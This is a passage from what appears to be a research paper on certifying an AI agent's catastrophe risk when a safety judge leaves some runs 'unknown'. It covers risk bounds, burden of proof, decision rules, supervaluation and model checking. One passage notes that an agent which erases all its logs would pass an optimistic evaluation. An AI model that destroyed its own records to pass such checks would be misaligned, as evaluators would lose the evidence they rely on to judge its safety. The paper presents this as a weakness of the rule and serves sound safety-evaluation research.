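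The width of the bounds is the probability that an outcome is missing. A larger sample doesn't reduce it, because the extra runs have missing outcomes too. Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%, which would leave a candidate's support uncertain by at least 98 percentage points. Three statisticians suggested a similarly cautious treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, and one of them, William Cochran, later judged the resulting error figures too large to be useful. For catastrophe judges, the acceptable width depends on ε. Missing 1% of answers is excellent for a survey, but a judge that returns "unknown" on 1% of runs can never be used to certify a risk below 0.1%.

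Manski recommends starting from the bounds and then adding assumptions, on the understanding that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. One moderate assumption limits how far the missing cases can differ from the observed ones. For a judge, the simplest version is that at most a share q of the unknown runs are catastrophes. The risk is then at most p + qu, and the policy passes if

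$$q \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon - p}{u}$$

For policy A the right-hand side is 0.04/0.06, or two thirds, and for policy B it is one third. The dispute about A narrows to whether more than two thirds of its unknown runs could be catastrophes. We may be able to answer that from known links between the unknown cases or by inspecting some of those runs.

A different assumption, that the true rate is the same in every data set, lets evaluators combine data sets. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients' survival rates lie between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Evaluators could similarly test policy A at two sites with different logging equipment. If one site gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.07 and the other an interval from 0 to 0.04, the risk is between 0.01 and 0.04, and A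 passes. This bound holds only if the agent is equally dangerous at both sites.

### The burden of proof

When ε falls inside the interval, an evaluator has to choose which completion to use. Choosing the optimistic completion means presuming the policy safe until the record shows harm, while choosing the pessimistic one means presuming it harmful until the record shows that it is safe.

If the judge's definite verdicts are right, the true risk is at least the optimistic risk and at most the pessimistic risk. An evaluator who relies on the optimistic risk therefore never rejects a safe policy but may accept a dangerous one, while an evaluator who relies on the pessimistic risk never accepts a dangerous policy but may reject a safe one. Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Manski quotes Heather Douglas on animal tests of dioxins,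 where too many false positives lead to overregulation and too many false negatives to underregulation. On this view, scientists cannot set a standard of evidence without considering the consequences of each error.

The usual argument for the pessimistic completion is that a catastrophe is far worse than a delay. Another is that the burden of proof should fall on whoever can supply the evidence. The developer of the water agent can obtain a street map or install a better logger, while the people of the north district can't, so putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to remove the doubt. Under the optimistic completion, a developer gains nothing by looking, since a map can only turn a pass into a fail. In the extreme case, an agent that erases all its logs has p = 0 and u = 1, and passes at any threshold.

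The optimistic completion is easier to defend when the gaps are unrelated to the agent's conduct, when people can undo the harm, or when people would also die without the agent. Under the pessimistic completion, every policy fails if u exceeds ε, including one that never touches a valve. If 1% of logs are corrupt and the threshold is 0.1%, for example, the logger causes the failure, and rejecting agents will not fix it.

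Suppose each run of the agent brings a benefit G, and a catastrophe causes a loss L. If the true risk is r, running the agent is worth G − Lr on average, and not running it is worth 0. The agent is worth running if r is below G/L, so G/L is a natural choice for ε. If people will not accept a catastrophe "even once", L is very large and ε is therefore very small. The water network's threshold of 0.05 corresponds to L = 20G.

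The true risk is known only to lie between p and p + u. Manski discusses two rules for deciding in such a position. The *maximin* rule picks the action whose worst outcome is best. Running the agent is worth at worst G − L(p + u), which is positive only if p + u < ε, so apart from ties this rule agrees with the pessimistic completion. The *minimax-regret* rule looks at how much worse each action could turn out than the best action available. When ε lies inside the interval, the largest possible regrets are

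$$\text{run: } L(p+u)-G \qquad\qquad \text{withhold: } G-Lp$$

Running has the smaller maximum regret if L(p + u) − G < G − Lp, which rearranges to

$$p+\frac{u}{2} \;<\; \varepsilon$$

So this rule compares the midpoint of the interval with the threshold. Running policy A could do worse than withholding it by up to 0.4G, while withholding it could forgo up to 0.8G, so the rule favors running it. For policy B the two figures are reversed, and the rule favors withholding it. The rule uses the midpoint because it balances the two possible losses. Counting half the unknown runs as catastrophes would give the same number, but the rule doesn't assume that half of them are.

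If the loss from a catastrophe is 200G instead of 20G, ε falls to 0.005, and both policies are unsafe under every completion. If the loss is 10G, ε is 0.1 and both are safe. The presumption affects the decision only for losses between these extremes, and the range of losses for which it matters narrows as u decreases.

A company that serves many cities can deploy the agent in only some of them. Manski shows that when a planner can give different treatments to different people, the minimax-regret choice is a mixture. In the model above, the company would deploy the agent in a share (ε − p)/u of the cities, which is two thirds for policy A and one third for policy B. That way, it doesn't rely on a single guess about the unknown runs.

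Minimax regret weighs a lost benefit as heavily as a harm of the same size. Anyone who thinks it worse to impose a danger on people than to deny them an improvement will want a rule closer to the pessimistic completion. The conventional error rates in medical trials don't settle how to weigh the two. Trials usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, but Manski points out that statistical theory offers no reason for these figures and that they ignore how much each error would hurt patients.

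### Estimating the bounds from test runs

Evaluators rarely know p and u exactly. They run the agent n times and count the verdicts. Suppose the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the agent's real use, and that all 300 of them are definite and none is a catastrophe. If the true risk were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)³⁰⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

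$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The bound is about 1%, or roughly 3/n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

Now suppose 3 of the 300 runs are unknown. Under the optimistic completion nothing changes, and the bound is still about 1%. Under the pessimistic completion there are 3 catastrophes in 300 runs, and the bound is the value of r at which a count of 3 or fewer has probability 5%:

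$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{300}{k} r^k (1-r)^{300-k} = 0.05$$

The solution is r ≈ 0.0256, or about 2.6%. At that value, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 catastrophes are 0.0004, 0.0033, 0.0128 and 0.0335, which add up to 0.05. This value of r is an upper bound on p + u, so it bounds the risk whatever happened in the three unknown runs. Those runs are 1% of the sample, and they raise the bound by a factor of about 2.6.

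An evaluator working from a sample can declare the policy safe if the upper bound on p + u is at most ε, and unsafe if a lower bound on p exceeds ε. Otherwise the result is undetermined, which can mean that there were too few runs or too many unknowns. More testing fixes only the shortage of runs. The table shows what happens as testing continues with no confirmed catastrophes and 1% of runs still unknown.

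| Test runs | Unknown runs | 95% upper bound, optimistic completion | 95% upper bound, pessimistic completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.010% | 1.1% |

The optimistic bound keeps shrinking towards zero, while the pessimistic one levels off at 1%. Molinari likewise distinguishes sampling error, which falls as the sample grows, from uncertainty due to missing data, which falls only if researchers collect better data.

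Unknown runs also increase the number of runs needed for testing. To show at 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs if all are definite and safe. If one run is unknown and counts as a catastrophe, the evaluator needs 473 runs, and with three unknown runs, 773. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same bounds to reinforcement learning policies, needs about 45 failure-free episodes to certify a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence, and finds that the requirement grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the threshold. Counting unknown runs as failures moves the observed rate closer to that threshold.

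*CORE-RL* suggests saving effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. But an evaluator who recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every run, and stops once it falls below ε, will pass unsafe policies more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) avoids this problem for a related quantity, the probability of a failure unlike any seen so far. It uses a bound that, with high probability, holds at every stage of testing at once, so evaluators may stop whenever the bound falls below the threshold.

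The scoring rule also determines what a zero-harm result can show. According to a theorem in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), if a type of harm is rare enough, finding none of it in any test within a fixed budget is not informative evidence of safety. But the harm rate depends on the rule, and a stricter judge that flags borderline outputs may raise it enough for the test to measure. The pessimistic completion is the strictest such rule, so a zero-harm result under it is stronger evidence, but a high rate may be due only to poor logs.

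All these bounds assume that the definite verdicts are correct. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a language-model judge of factual answers that abstains when uncertain, with a high-confidence guarantee that at most a share α of its remaining verdicts are wrong. If a catastrophe judge had the same guarantee, in the worst case every error would be a missed catastrophe, and the upper end of the interval would become p + u + α(1 − u). For policy A with α = 0.01, it would rise from 0.07 to about 0.079. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for language-model labels, using outside checks of the labels' accuracy.

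### Leaving out the unknown runs

An evaluator may prefer to discard the unknown runs and report the share of catastrophes among the rest. With enough runs, this estimate approaches

$$m = \frac{p}{1-u}$$

To see when it is right, let q be the actual share of catastrophes among the unknown runs. The true risk is (1 − u)m + uq, so the estimate falls short of it by

$$\text{risk} - m = u\,(q-m)$$

The difference is zero only if there are no unknown runs or if q = m, that is, if catastrophes are as common among the unknown runs as among the judged ones. Statisticians call data *missing at random* when whether a value is missing is independent of the value itself, which here means q = m. The estimate always lies inside the risk interval, so the judged runs can never rule it out. For this reason, Molinari calls the missing-at-random assumption non-refutable.

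It fails badly when a catastrophe tends to destroy its own record. Suppose a serious flood at a pumping station usually cuts the power to the logger. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 are catastrophes, and the logger fails in 40 of those 50. It also fails in 19 (2%) of the 950 safe runs.

| | Judged | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Safe | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

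An evaluator who drops the unknown runs finds 10 catastrophes in 941, or 1.1%. The 95% upper bound from those runs is about 1.8%, so the policy would pass at a threshold of 2%, even though the true rate in these runs is 5%. Ten times as many runs with the same pattern would bring the upper bound closer to 1.1% and make the evaluator more confident of the wrong answer. The risk interval, from 1.0% to 6.9%, contains the true rate. It also contains the 2% threshold, so the verdict is "undetermined".

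Leaving out the unknown runs can also make the policy look more dangerous than it is. This happens if the agent froze before taking any action in most of them, because q is then lower than m.

Dropping runs is legitimate when chance alone decides which ones get a verdict, for example if the evaluators can inspect only a tenth of the logs and choose that tenth at random. Manski thinks ideal randomized experiments may be the only case where scientists agree that data are missing at random. Some researchers make the weaker assumption that missing cases resemble observed ones with similar characteristics. In the flood example, they would compare unknown runs only with judged runs at the same pumping station. Even this assumption fails if floods at a station cut the power to its logger.

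Evaluators can replace the missing-at-random assumption with evidence by having experts investigate a random sample of the unknown runs. If the experts could establish what happened in 20 of the 59 unknown runs above, they would find about 14 catastrophes on average, rather than the none or one expected under that assumption. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly estimates a model's failure rate by combining a small expert-labelled sample with a much larger set of labels from an unreliable automatic judge.

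## Safe under every admissible completion

The risk interval doesn't account for known links between unknown histories. Its upper end for policy A, 0.07, counts both h2 and h3 as catastrophes, although only one of them can be. Supervaluation, which keeps only the verdicts that hold under every admissible completion, takes these links into account. Philosophers developed it for names that refer to nothing and words without sharp boundaries, but it also works for the safety of a policy.

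### Supertruth and penumbral connections

In *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* (1966), van Fraassen considers sentences such as "Pegasus has a white hind leg". Pegasus doesn't exist, so nothing makes the sentence true or false. A *classical valuation* keeps every truth value that the facts determine, fills the gaps by giving each simple sentence about Pegasus an arbitrary value, and assigns values to compound sentences by ordinary logic. Under the *supervaluation*, a sentence is true if every classical valuation makes it true, false if every one makes it false, and otherwise has no value. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" therefore has no value, but "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he does not" is true, because every classical valuation makes one half true. All the theorems of ordinary logic also remain true, since they are true under every classical valuation.

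A classical valuation corresponds to a completion of a judge. Van Fraassen allows all completions, while Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, allows only some. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, since we could make both words precise in a way that fits the blob. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the words precise would apply both to the same shade.

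Fine calls logical relations between borderline cases *penumbral connections*. Some involve a single word, as in "if Herbert is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs", and others involve different words, as in "if the blob is red, it is not pink". An admissible way of making the language precise must respect all these connections. On Fine's account, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the language completely precise. He calls this "super-truth" and describes it as a "principle of non-pedantry", because a sentence can be true despite its vagueness if the missing precision would make no difference.

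Fine also argues that no other account meets four reasonable conditions. Ordinary logic must hold once every word is precise, and it must always be possible to make every word precise. A sentence that is already true or false must keep that truth value as words become more precise, a property Kleene's tables share. If a sentence is indefinite, some way of adding precision must make it true and another must make it false. Kleene's tables fail this last condition because they leave "h2 is a catastrophe or h3 is a catastrophe" unknown, although no admissible completion makes it false.

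Fine's theory concerns deficient meaning, which he distinguishes from lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about the hospital's location is a lack of knowledge. The same calculation works for it, but each admissible completion is a way the city might be, and if all the completions agree, the evidence already settles the question.

### Three results about policies

Let 𝒜 be the set of admissible completions. A policy π is *supervaluationally safe* if its risk is at most ε under all of them:

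$$\max_{C \in \mathcal{A}} R_C(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

It is supervaluationally unsafe if its risk exceeds ε under every admissible completion, and undetermined otherwise. Neither van Fraassen nor Fine discusses risk, but three results follow directly from these definitions.

If the pessimistic completion is admissible, the new test is the same as the pessimistic test. No other completion gives a policy a higher risk, so the maximum above is p + u.

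This covers a large class of links, such as "if 24 hours without water is a catastrophe, so is 48". Counting both outages as catastrophes satisfies the link, and so does counting both as safe. Suppose a judge returns "unknown" on ten histories, with outages of one to ten days. Without links, they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 completions. If a longer outage is always at least as bad, only 11 remain, one for each place to draw the line between safe and catastrophic. But the line can still fall below one day or above ten, so the risk interval keeps both its end points and no more policies pass than before.

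The same kind of link can be more useful when it connects a history judged unknown to one with a definite verdict. If the judge calls a 48-hour outage safe and a 24-hour outage unknown, the shorter outage must be safe too. The evaluators should change the unknown verdict to safe before they calculate u.

The second result applies when the links exclude the pessimistic completion. Every other completion counts at least one unknown history as safe, so the maximum is below p + u for every policy that can produce all the unknown histories, at least when there are finitely many. In the water network, exactly one of h2 and h3 is a catastrophe, which leaves two admissible completions. The table applies both to policies A and B, and to a new policy D that mostly cuts off the north.

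| Policy | Probability of poisoning | Probability of h2 (north cut off) | Probability of h3 (south cut off) | Risk if the hospital is in the north | Risk if it is in the south | Pessimistic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

With ε = 0.05, the link makes policy A safe and policy B unsafe, though both were undetermined without it. Because both policies cut off the two districts equally often, the link implies that half of each policy's unknown runs are catastrophes, even if we don't know where the hospital is. That share is below A's limit of two thirds and above B's limit of one third.

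Policy D has the same risk interval as A but is still undetermined, so p and u alone no longer determine the verdict. We also need to know how often a policy produces each unknown history. If the evaluators know that at most m histories in a group are catastrophes, and nothing else links the unknown histories, then in the worst case the catastrophes include the m histories in the group that the policy produces most often and every unknown history outside the group.

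The worst completion therefore depends on the policy. It puts the hospital in the north for D and in the south for a policy that mostly cuts off the south. Without links, evaluators can apply one total judge, the pessimistic completion, to every policy. With the hospital link, no single completion gives the right verdict on all policies, so evaluators must check several, which can take a lot of computation in a large system.

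The third result lets evaluators rank policies whose risk intervals overlap. Let the policy π have confirmed risk p and produce each history h with probability P(h), and let p′ and P′(h) be the same quantities for a policy π′. Under a completion C, their risks differ by

$$R_C(\pi)-R_C(\pi') \;=\; (p-p') \;+ \sum_{h\,:\,J(h)=?,\;C(h)=\text{catastrophe}} \big(P(h)-P'(h)\big)$$

An unknown history that both policies produce equally often adds nothing to the sum. To find the largest possible difference, count as catastrophes only the unknown histories that π produces more often than π′:

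$$\max_{C}\,\big[R_C(\pi)-R_C(\pi')\big] \;=\; (p-p') \;+ \sum_{h\,:\,J(h)=?} \max\big(0,\;P(h)-P'(h)\big)$$

If this number is zero or less, π is at least as safe as π′ under every completion. For example, suppose policy E poisons the supply with probability 0.03, cuts off the north with probability 0.04 and cuts off the south with probability 0.02. Its risk interval, 0.03 to 0.09, overlaps A's. But A's risk minus E's is at most −0.02 + 0 + 0.01 = −0.01, so A is safer than E by at least 0.01 wherever the hospital is.

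With links, the maximum needs to cover only the admissible completions, so links that had no effect on the pass mark can decide a comparison. Suppose policy F causes a 24-hour outage in 3% of its runs, policy G causes a 48-hour outage in 3% of its runs, and nothing else goes wrong. The judge returns "unknown" on both outages, so both policies have a risk interval from 0 to 0.03. F is riskier than G only if the 24-hour outage is a catastrophe and the 48-hour one is not. The link excludes that completion, so F is at least as safe as G under every admissible completion.

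When outages vary in length, the condition is that, for every length, the probability of either a confirmed catastrophe or an unknown outage at least that long is no higher under F than under G. Statisticians call a condition of this form first-order stochastic dominance. It leaves many pairs of policies unranked, and the safer policy in a ranked pair may still fail the threshold.

### A safe policy that nobody can name

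Suppose one policy always cuts off the north district and another always cuts off the south. If the hospital is in the north, the first policy has a risk of 1 and the second a risk of 0. If it is in the south, the risks are reversed. The statement "One of these two policies is safe" is therefore supertrue, although neither policy is supervaluationally safe. Kleene's tables leave the statement unknown. Supervaluation makes it true but doesn't provide a *witness*, meaning a particular policy that makes it true.

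The same objection arises for vague words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that supervaluationists must accept that, for some number n, somebody was a child when n days old but not a day later, because this is true however we make "child" precise. They add that they don't mean childhood has a sharp boundary. To critics, this looks like asserting that something exists and then taking it back. For a city, the problem is practical, because it has to install one particular policy.

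Research on safe exploration has a close parallel. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) study robots that learn about an environment in which some mistakes are irreversible. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when the operators recall the robot, a return policy will bring it home with probability at least δ. In one of their examples, a robot can travel from its start to B, but it doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds it is in. The way back runs through U in one world and through L in the other. Each world has a return policy, but no single policy works in both, so going to B is unsafe.

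The two situations differ in the order of "for every" and "there is":

$$\forall\,\text{world}\;\exists\,\text{return policy that works} \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \exists\,\text{return policy}\;\forall\,\text{world, it works}$$

Moldovan and Abbeel consider a definition of the form on the left and reject it because of this example. Their own definition requires one return policy for all worlds, but it averages that policy's success over the worlds, whereas supervaluation would take the worst case. They prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute, and may reject some safe policies.

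Supervaluationists reply that an "or" statement can be true even if neither part is true on every reading. Fine compares vagueness with ambiguity. If John went fishing, "John went to the bank" is true if "bank" means a river bank and false if it means a money bank, but "John went to the bank or he did not" is true in both senses. Which half is true depends on the reading, and Fine calls this "truth-value shift". He suggests that "A or B" seems wrong in such cases because people hear it as "clearly A or clearly B".

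On this view, "definitely, one of the policies is safe" is true and "one of the policies is definitely safe" is false. Fine objects that three-valued logics cannot distinguish the two, because in those logics the second follows from the first. A safety certificate has to name a policy, so it requires the second, stronger statement. The definition of supervaluational safety already requires this, since it applies to one policy at a time. The objection is therefore a reason not to deploy a policy just because some policy on a list must be safe, but it is not a reason to reject the definition.

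Requiring a witness inside the judge as well would be a mistake. Fine describes an account, adapted from intuitionistic logic, on which "A or B" is true only if A is true or B is true. A judge that followed it would, like Kleene's tables, return "unknown" when the agent cuts off both districts at once, because neither outage is known to be the one that hit the hospital, even though we know that one of them did.

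Two remedies produce a policy that evaluators can name, and the first is to gather information before acting. A single policy that consults a street map and then cuts off only the district without the hospital is safe under both completions. Moldovan and Abbeel's robot could likewise return safely if it could learn the right route before choosing.

The other remedy is to mix policies. Suppose one policy cuts off the north in 8% of runs and another cuts off the south in 8%, and both carry out ordinary repairs the rest of the time. Each has a risk of 0.08 or 0, depending on where the hospital is, so neither passes at 0.05. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between them cuts off each district in 4% of runs, so its risk is 0.04 under both completions and it passes. Mixing works here because the missing fact affects the two policies in opposite ways. It would not be enough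 for the policies that cut off a district in every run, since their mixture has a risk of 0.5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supervaluationists must also give up some ordinary rules of inference, including contraposition, which turns "if p then q" into "if not q then not p". Supervaluationists equate truth with supertruth, which is truth under every admissible completion, so from the premise that a policy is safe they can infer that it is definitely safe. Policy D is not definitely safe, but it doesn't follow that D is unsafe. An evaluator who treats a failure to prove safety as proof of danger is wrongly applying contraposition.

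### Who decides which completions are admissible

The hospital link assumes that the city has only one hospital, which evaluators can check. If the city has opened a second hospital in the other district, h2 and h3 are both catastrophes, Policy A's risk is 0.07, and the test has passed an unsafe policy. Omitting a true link is less dangerous than including a false one, because it only adds completions to 𝒜. This can change "safe" or "unsafe" to "undetermined", but never "safe" to "unsafe" or the reverse.

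With vague concepts, the set of admissible completions is itself vague. Perhaps everyone accepts a completion that draws the line at three days without water and rejects one that draws it at three minutes. Some lines in between are borderline cases of admissible ones. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. Some regard it as an illusion, pointing out that people don't talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that repeating "borderline", like repeating "million", is perfectly meaningful, but people avoid it because it is confusing.

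Fine extends his theory to cases where it is vague which completions are admissible. There are then several candidate sets of completions, and if it is also vague which sets are candidates, there are several candidate collections of sets, and so on. A sentence is true if it is true on all admissible ways of drawing all these boundaries. Fine sees no natural point at which the hierarchy should stop, and gives no firm answer on whether there is a perfectly precise language for describing it.

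An evaluator can often avoid deciding which completions are admissible by testing a policy against the union of all the candidate sets that anyone seriously defends. A policy that is safe under every completion in the union is safe under every completion in each set. If the union contains every possible completion, this is the pessimistic test, which a policy passes when p + u is at most ε. Disputes about admissibility therefore matter only for policies that pass under some candidate set and have p + u above ε. For policy A, for example, the parties need to agree only on whether an admissible completion can count both outages as catastrophes.

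Developers also have an incentive to argue for excluding completions, because each exclusion can lower the maximum risk of their policy but never raise it. If the burden of proof falls on the developer, it should have to justify every link it relies on, and an exclusion that nobody can defend should have no effect.

### One favourable completion

Supervaluation requires agreement among all admissible completions. A dual theory, *subvaluationism*, requires only one. Dominic Hyde proposed it in 1997 as a theory of vagueness on which a borderline statement is both true and false. A sentence is true if at least one admissible way of making it precise makes it true. Applied to risk, this gives the test

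$$\min_{C \in \mathcal{A}} R_C(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

A policy passes exactly when it is not supervaluationally unsafe, meaning that it is safe under at least one admissible completion. If the optimistic completion is admissible, this test is equivalent to the optimistic test. In the water network, policy D passes because its risk is 0.02 if the hospital is in the south.

Subvaluationism has its own version of the missing witness problem. A subvaluationist accepts both "the north policy is safe" and "the south policy is safe", because the first is true under one completion and the second under the other. But they don't accept "both policies are safe", which is true under neither. A city that approved both policies on this basis and ran them in alternate weeks would be certain to cut off its hospital.

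Odrowąż-Sypniewska argues in *Heaps and Gluts* that subvaluationism shares all the main shortcomings of supervaluationism. Hyde himself later argued in *The prospects of a paraconsistent response to vagueness* that the two theories are equally compelling and equally objectionable. He may be right about the logic, but for approving an agent, the subvaluational test has the same drawback as the optimistic one, since its mistakes let dangerous policies through.

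### Averaging over the completions

Between the best and the worst completion lies the option of averaging. Give each admissible completion a weight $w_C$, with the weights adding up to 1. The average risk is then

$$\sum_{C \in \mathcal{A}} w_C\,R_C(\pi) \;=\; p \;+ \sum_{h\,:\,J(h)=?} d(h)\,P(h)$$

where d(h) is the total weight of the completions that count h as a catastrophe. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, describes the same construction for vague sentences. A sentence has a degree of truth equal to the share of "sharpenings", or admissible completions, that make it true. These degrees behave like probabilities, so they respect links. If the two hospital locations have equal weight, "h2 is a catastrophe" and "h3 is a catastrophe" each have degree ½, and "h2 or h3 is a catastrophe" has degree 1. The usual rule in many-valued logic gives an "or" the value of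 its highest part, which here would be only ½.

Policy A's risk is 0.04 under both completions, so the weights don't affect its average. Policy D's average risk is 0.02 + 0.04w, where w is the weight on the hospital being in the north, so D passes the 0.05 threshold if w is at most 0.75. When the missing fact is a location, evaluators can defend a weight with evidence, such as an old address book.

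An average risk can hide a harm that would occur in every run. Suppose there is a 4% chance, on the evidence, that the hospital is in the north. The north policy then has an average risk of 0.04 and passes. But its runs all depend on the same missing fact, so there is a 4% chance that it cuts off the hospital every time. The average does not distinguish this policy from one whose runs each have an independent 4% chance of catastrophe.

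The risk must also be calculated in each world before it is averaged. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely worlds, where an unsafe policy looks safe in a model that averages the worlds' transition probabilities. The same can happen with a faulty valve that either always opens on command or never does, with probability ½ each. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. In reality, it has a 50% chance of never succeeding.

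It is less clear what the weights measure when the concept is vague. Suppose the threshold for a catastrophe may fall anywhere from one to nine days without water, and an outage lasts three days. If we spread the weight evenly over the days, the share on thresholds of three days or less is (3 − 1)/(9 − 1), or one quarter. If we spread it evenly over the logarithm of the duration, so that equal ratios count equally, the share is log 3/log 9, or one half. Nothing in the concept of a catastrophe favors either scale, but switching from the first to the second doubles the outage's contribution to the average risk.

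The philosopher Timothy Williamson's *epistemicism* would give the weights a clearer meaning. On this theory, every vague word has a sharp boundary, and vagueness is ignorance of where it lies. The boundary depends on how the whole community uses the word, and a slight change in usage would move it, so a guess about a borderline case could be right only by luck. Exactly one completion is then true even when the judge's concept is vague, and a completion's weight can express someone's confidence that it is the true one. The theory also justifies the supervaluational test, because a policy that is safe under every admissible completion is in fact safe if the true completion is among them.

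Many philosophers find it incredible that rough everyday words have exact boundaries, as epistemicism claims. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, raises a further difficulty for moral words. To explain why a word's boundary is unknowable, epistemicism needs small changes in usage to shift what the word refers to. But two communities that applied "permissible" by different standards would still seem to disagree about the same thing, which suggests that such changes don't shift what it refers to. The difficulty extends to "catastrophe" insofar as calling something a catastrophe is a moral judgement.

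Even if borderline cases produce ordinary uncertainty, the average may not be the right guide. Williams would let uncertainty about the facts affect what an agent should do, but not uncertainty about what matters. An evaluator who agrees could average over possible locations of the hospital, but could average over different standards of harm only if uncertainty about those standards counts as factual. Williams leans towards treating indeterminacy as factual uncertainty if epistemicism is true, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

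### Acting when the verdict is indeterminate

If no completion is the true one and the weights have no clear meaning, someone must still decide whether to run policy D. Williams studies such choices through a thought experiment. A person named Alpha enters a machine, and a person named Omega comes out. It is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about his own welfare, and can make a small investment now that will bring Omega thousands of dollars. The outcomes have these values for Alpha:

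| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Investing is the better choice under one completion, and rejecting is better under the other. Alpha already knows all the facts, so there is no 50% chance that Alpha is Omega. If there were, investing would be worth 0 on average and rejecting −40, so investing would be the better choice.

Williams starts from the dominance principle that an action is impermissible if it is impermissible under every sharpening. The rule *Caprice* adds that every other action is permissible, so Alpha may do either. Under another rule, *Randomize*, Alpha should choose at random, investing with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings under which investing is recommended.

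When used to approve policies, Caprice permits every policy that is not supervaluationally unsafe, so it agrees with the subvaluational test. It permits A and D and forbids B. If the two hospital locations are weighted equally, Randomize approves D with probability ½. Williams designed these rules for cases in which there is nothing left to find out. Randomizing would be a strange way to handle a missing street map, since anyone with the map could avoid the gamble.

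In the later paper, Williams accepts a similar rule but adds that a moral agent chooses a definitely permissible option over one that is only indeterminately permissible. In his example, someone who has promised to bring a bird something blue can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork, and should bring the spoon. The fork would fulfil the promise only if an arbitrary decision about the word "blue" went the right way, so bringing it is an unreliable way to keep one's word. By the same reasoning, a city should run policy A rather than policy D, though the rule permits both.

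Under a stricter principle, which Williams mentions but does not develop, it is wrong to bring about a situation in which a wrong outcome is not definitely absent. For catastrophes, this requires supervaluational safety. The principle is of little use for guiding action when every option is borderline. If the city already depends on an agent, switching it off may also lead to an unknown history, and the principle then forbids both running and stopping the agent. The city then needs a way to choose the least bad option, such as the ranking by largest risk difference.

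The wording of a safety rule can also settle borderline cases in advance. Williams compares a rule that values blue things with one that values things of which it is *true* that they are blue. The two are equivalent in ordinary logic, but if borderline statements are neither true nor false, the second rule ignores borderline blue things. Safety rules worded like the second rule work like Bochvar's external connectives. "Avoid anything of which it is true that it is a catastrophe" amounts to the optimistic completion, "do only what it is true to call safe" amounts to the pessimistic one, and both lose the information in the hospital link.

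*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (Rinard, 2015) represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. An action is determinately permissible if all of them permit it and determinately impermissible if none does. If they disagree, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. These three outcomes match the three-way verdict on policies. Williams objects that applying the theory to an indeterminate case just leaves the person with the original question. An evaluator can report "undetermined", but the operator of the water network still has to decide what to do.

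Caprice can permit repeated decisions that are harmful in combination. An operator could run the north policy one week because the hospital may be in the south, and the south policy the next because it may be in the north. Each choice is permissible on its own, but together they cut off the hospital. Williams's proposal, called *mind-making*, is that someone who acts on one sharpening thereby resolves to keep acting on it in later cases. This prevents the switching and suits a vague standard, where consistency may be the most one can require. It works poorly when the operator doesn't know where the hospital is, because an operator who acts on the wrong location will repeat the mistake every week.

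In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss argues that there are no essentially diachronic norms of rationality, so rationality imposes no such requirements across time. She also raises objections to Williams's theory. A catastrophe judge can block the alternation without settling that dispute by judging a single history that covers both weeks. Both districts lose their water in that history, so it is a catastrophe under every admissible completion, and the judge can say so before the second week begins.

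## Checking a policy against a model with unknown labels

The calculations so far list every history and its probability. The water network has only four histories, but an agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps can produce 10²⁰ action sequences. If evaluators have a finite model of the agent and its environment, a program called a *model checker* can cover all the histories without listing them. Bruns and Godefroid worked out how to do this when some facts in the model are unknown.

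### State graphs with missing labels

A model checker takes a finite model of a system and a desired property, and determines automatically whether the system has the property. The model is usually a *Kripke structure*, a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows lead from each state to the states that may follow it. Labels record which basic statements, or *atoms*, are true in each state. The graph combines the policy with its environment, so a history is a path through it. Every state has at least one outgoing arrow, and a run that has ended repeats its last state forever.

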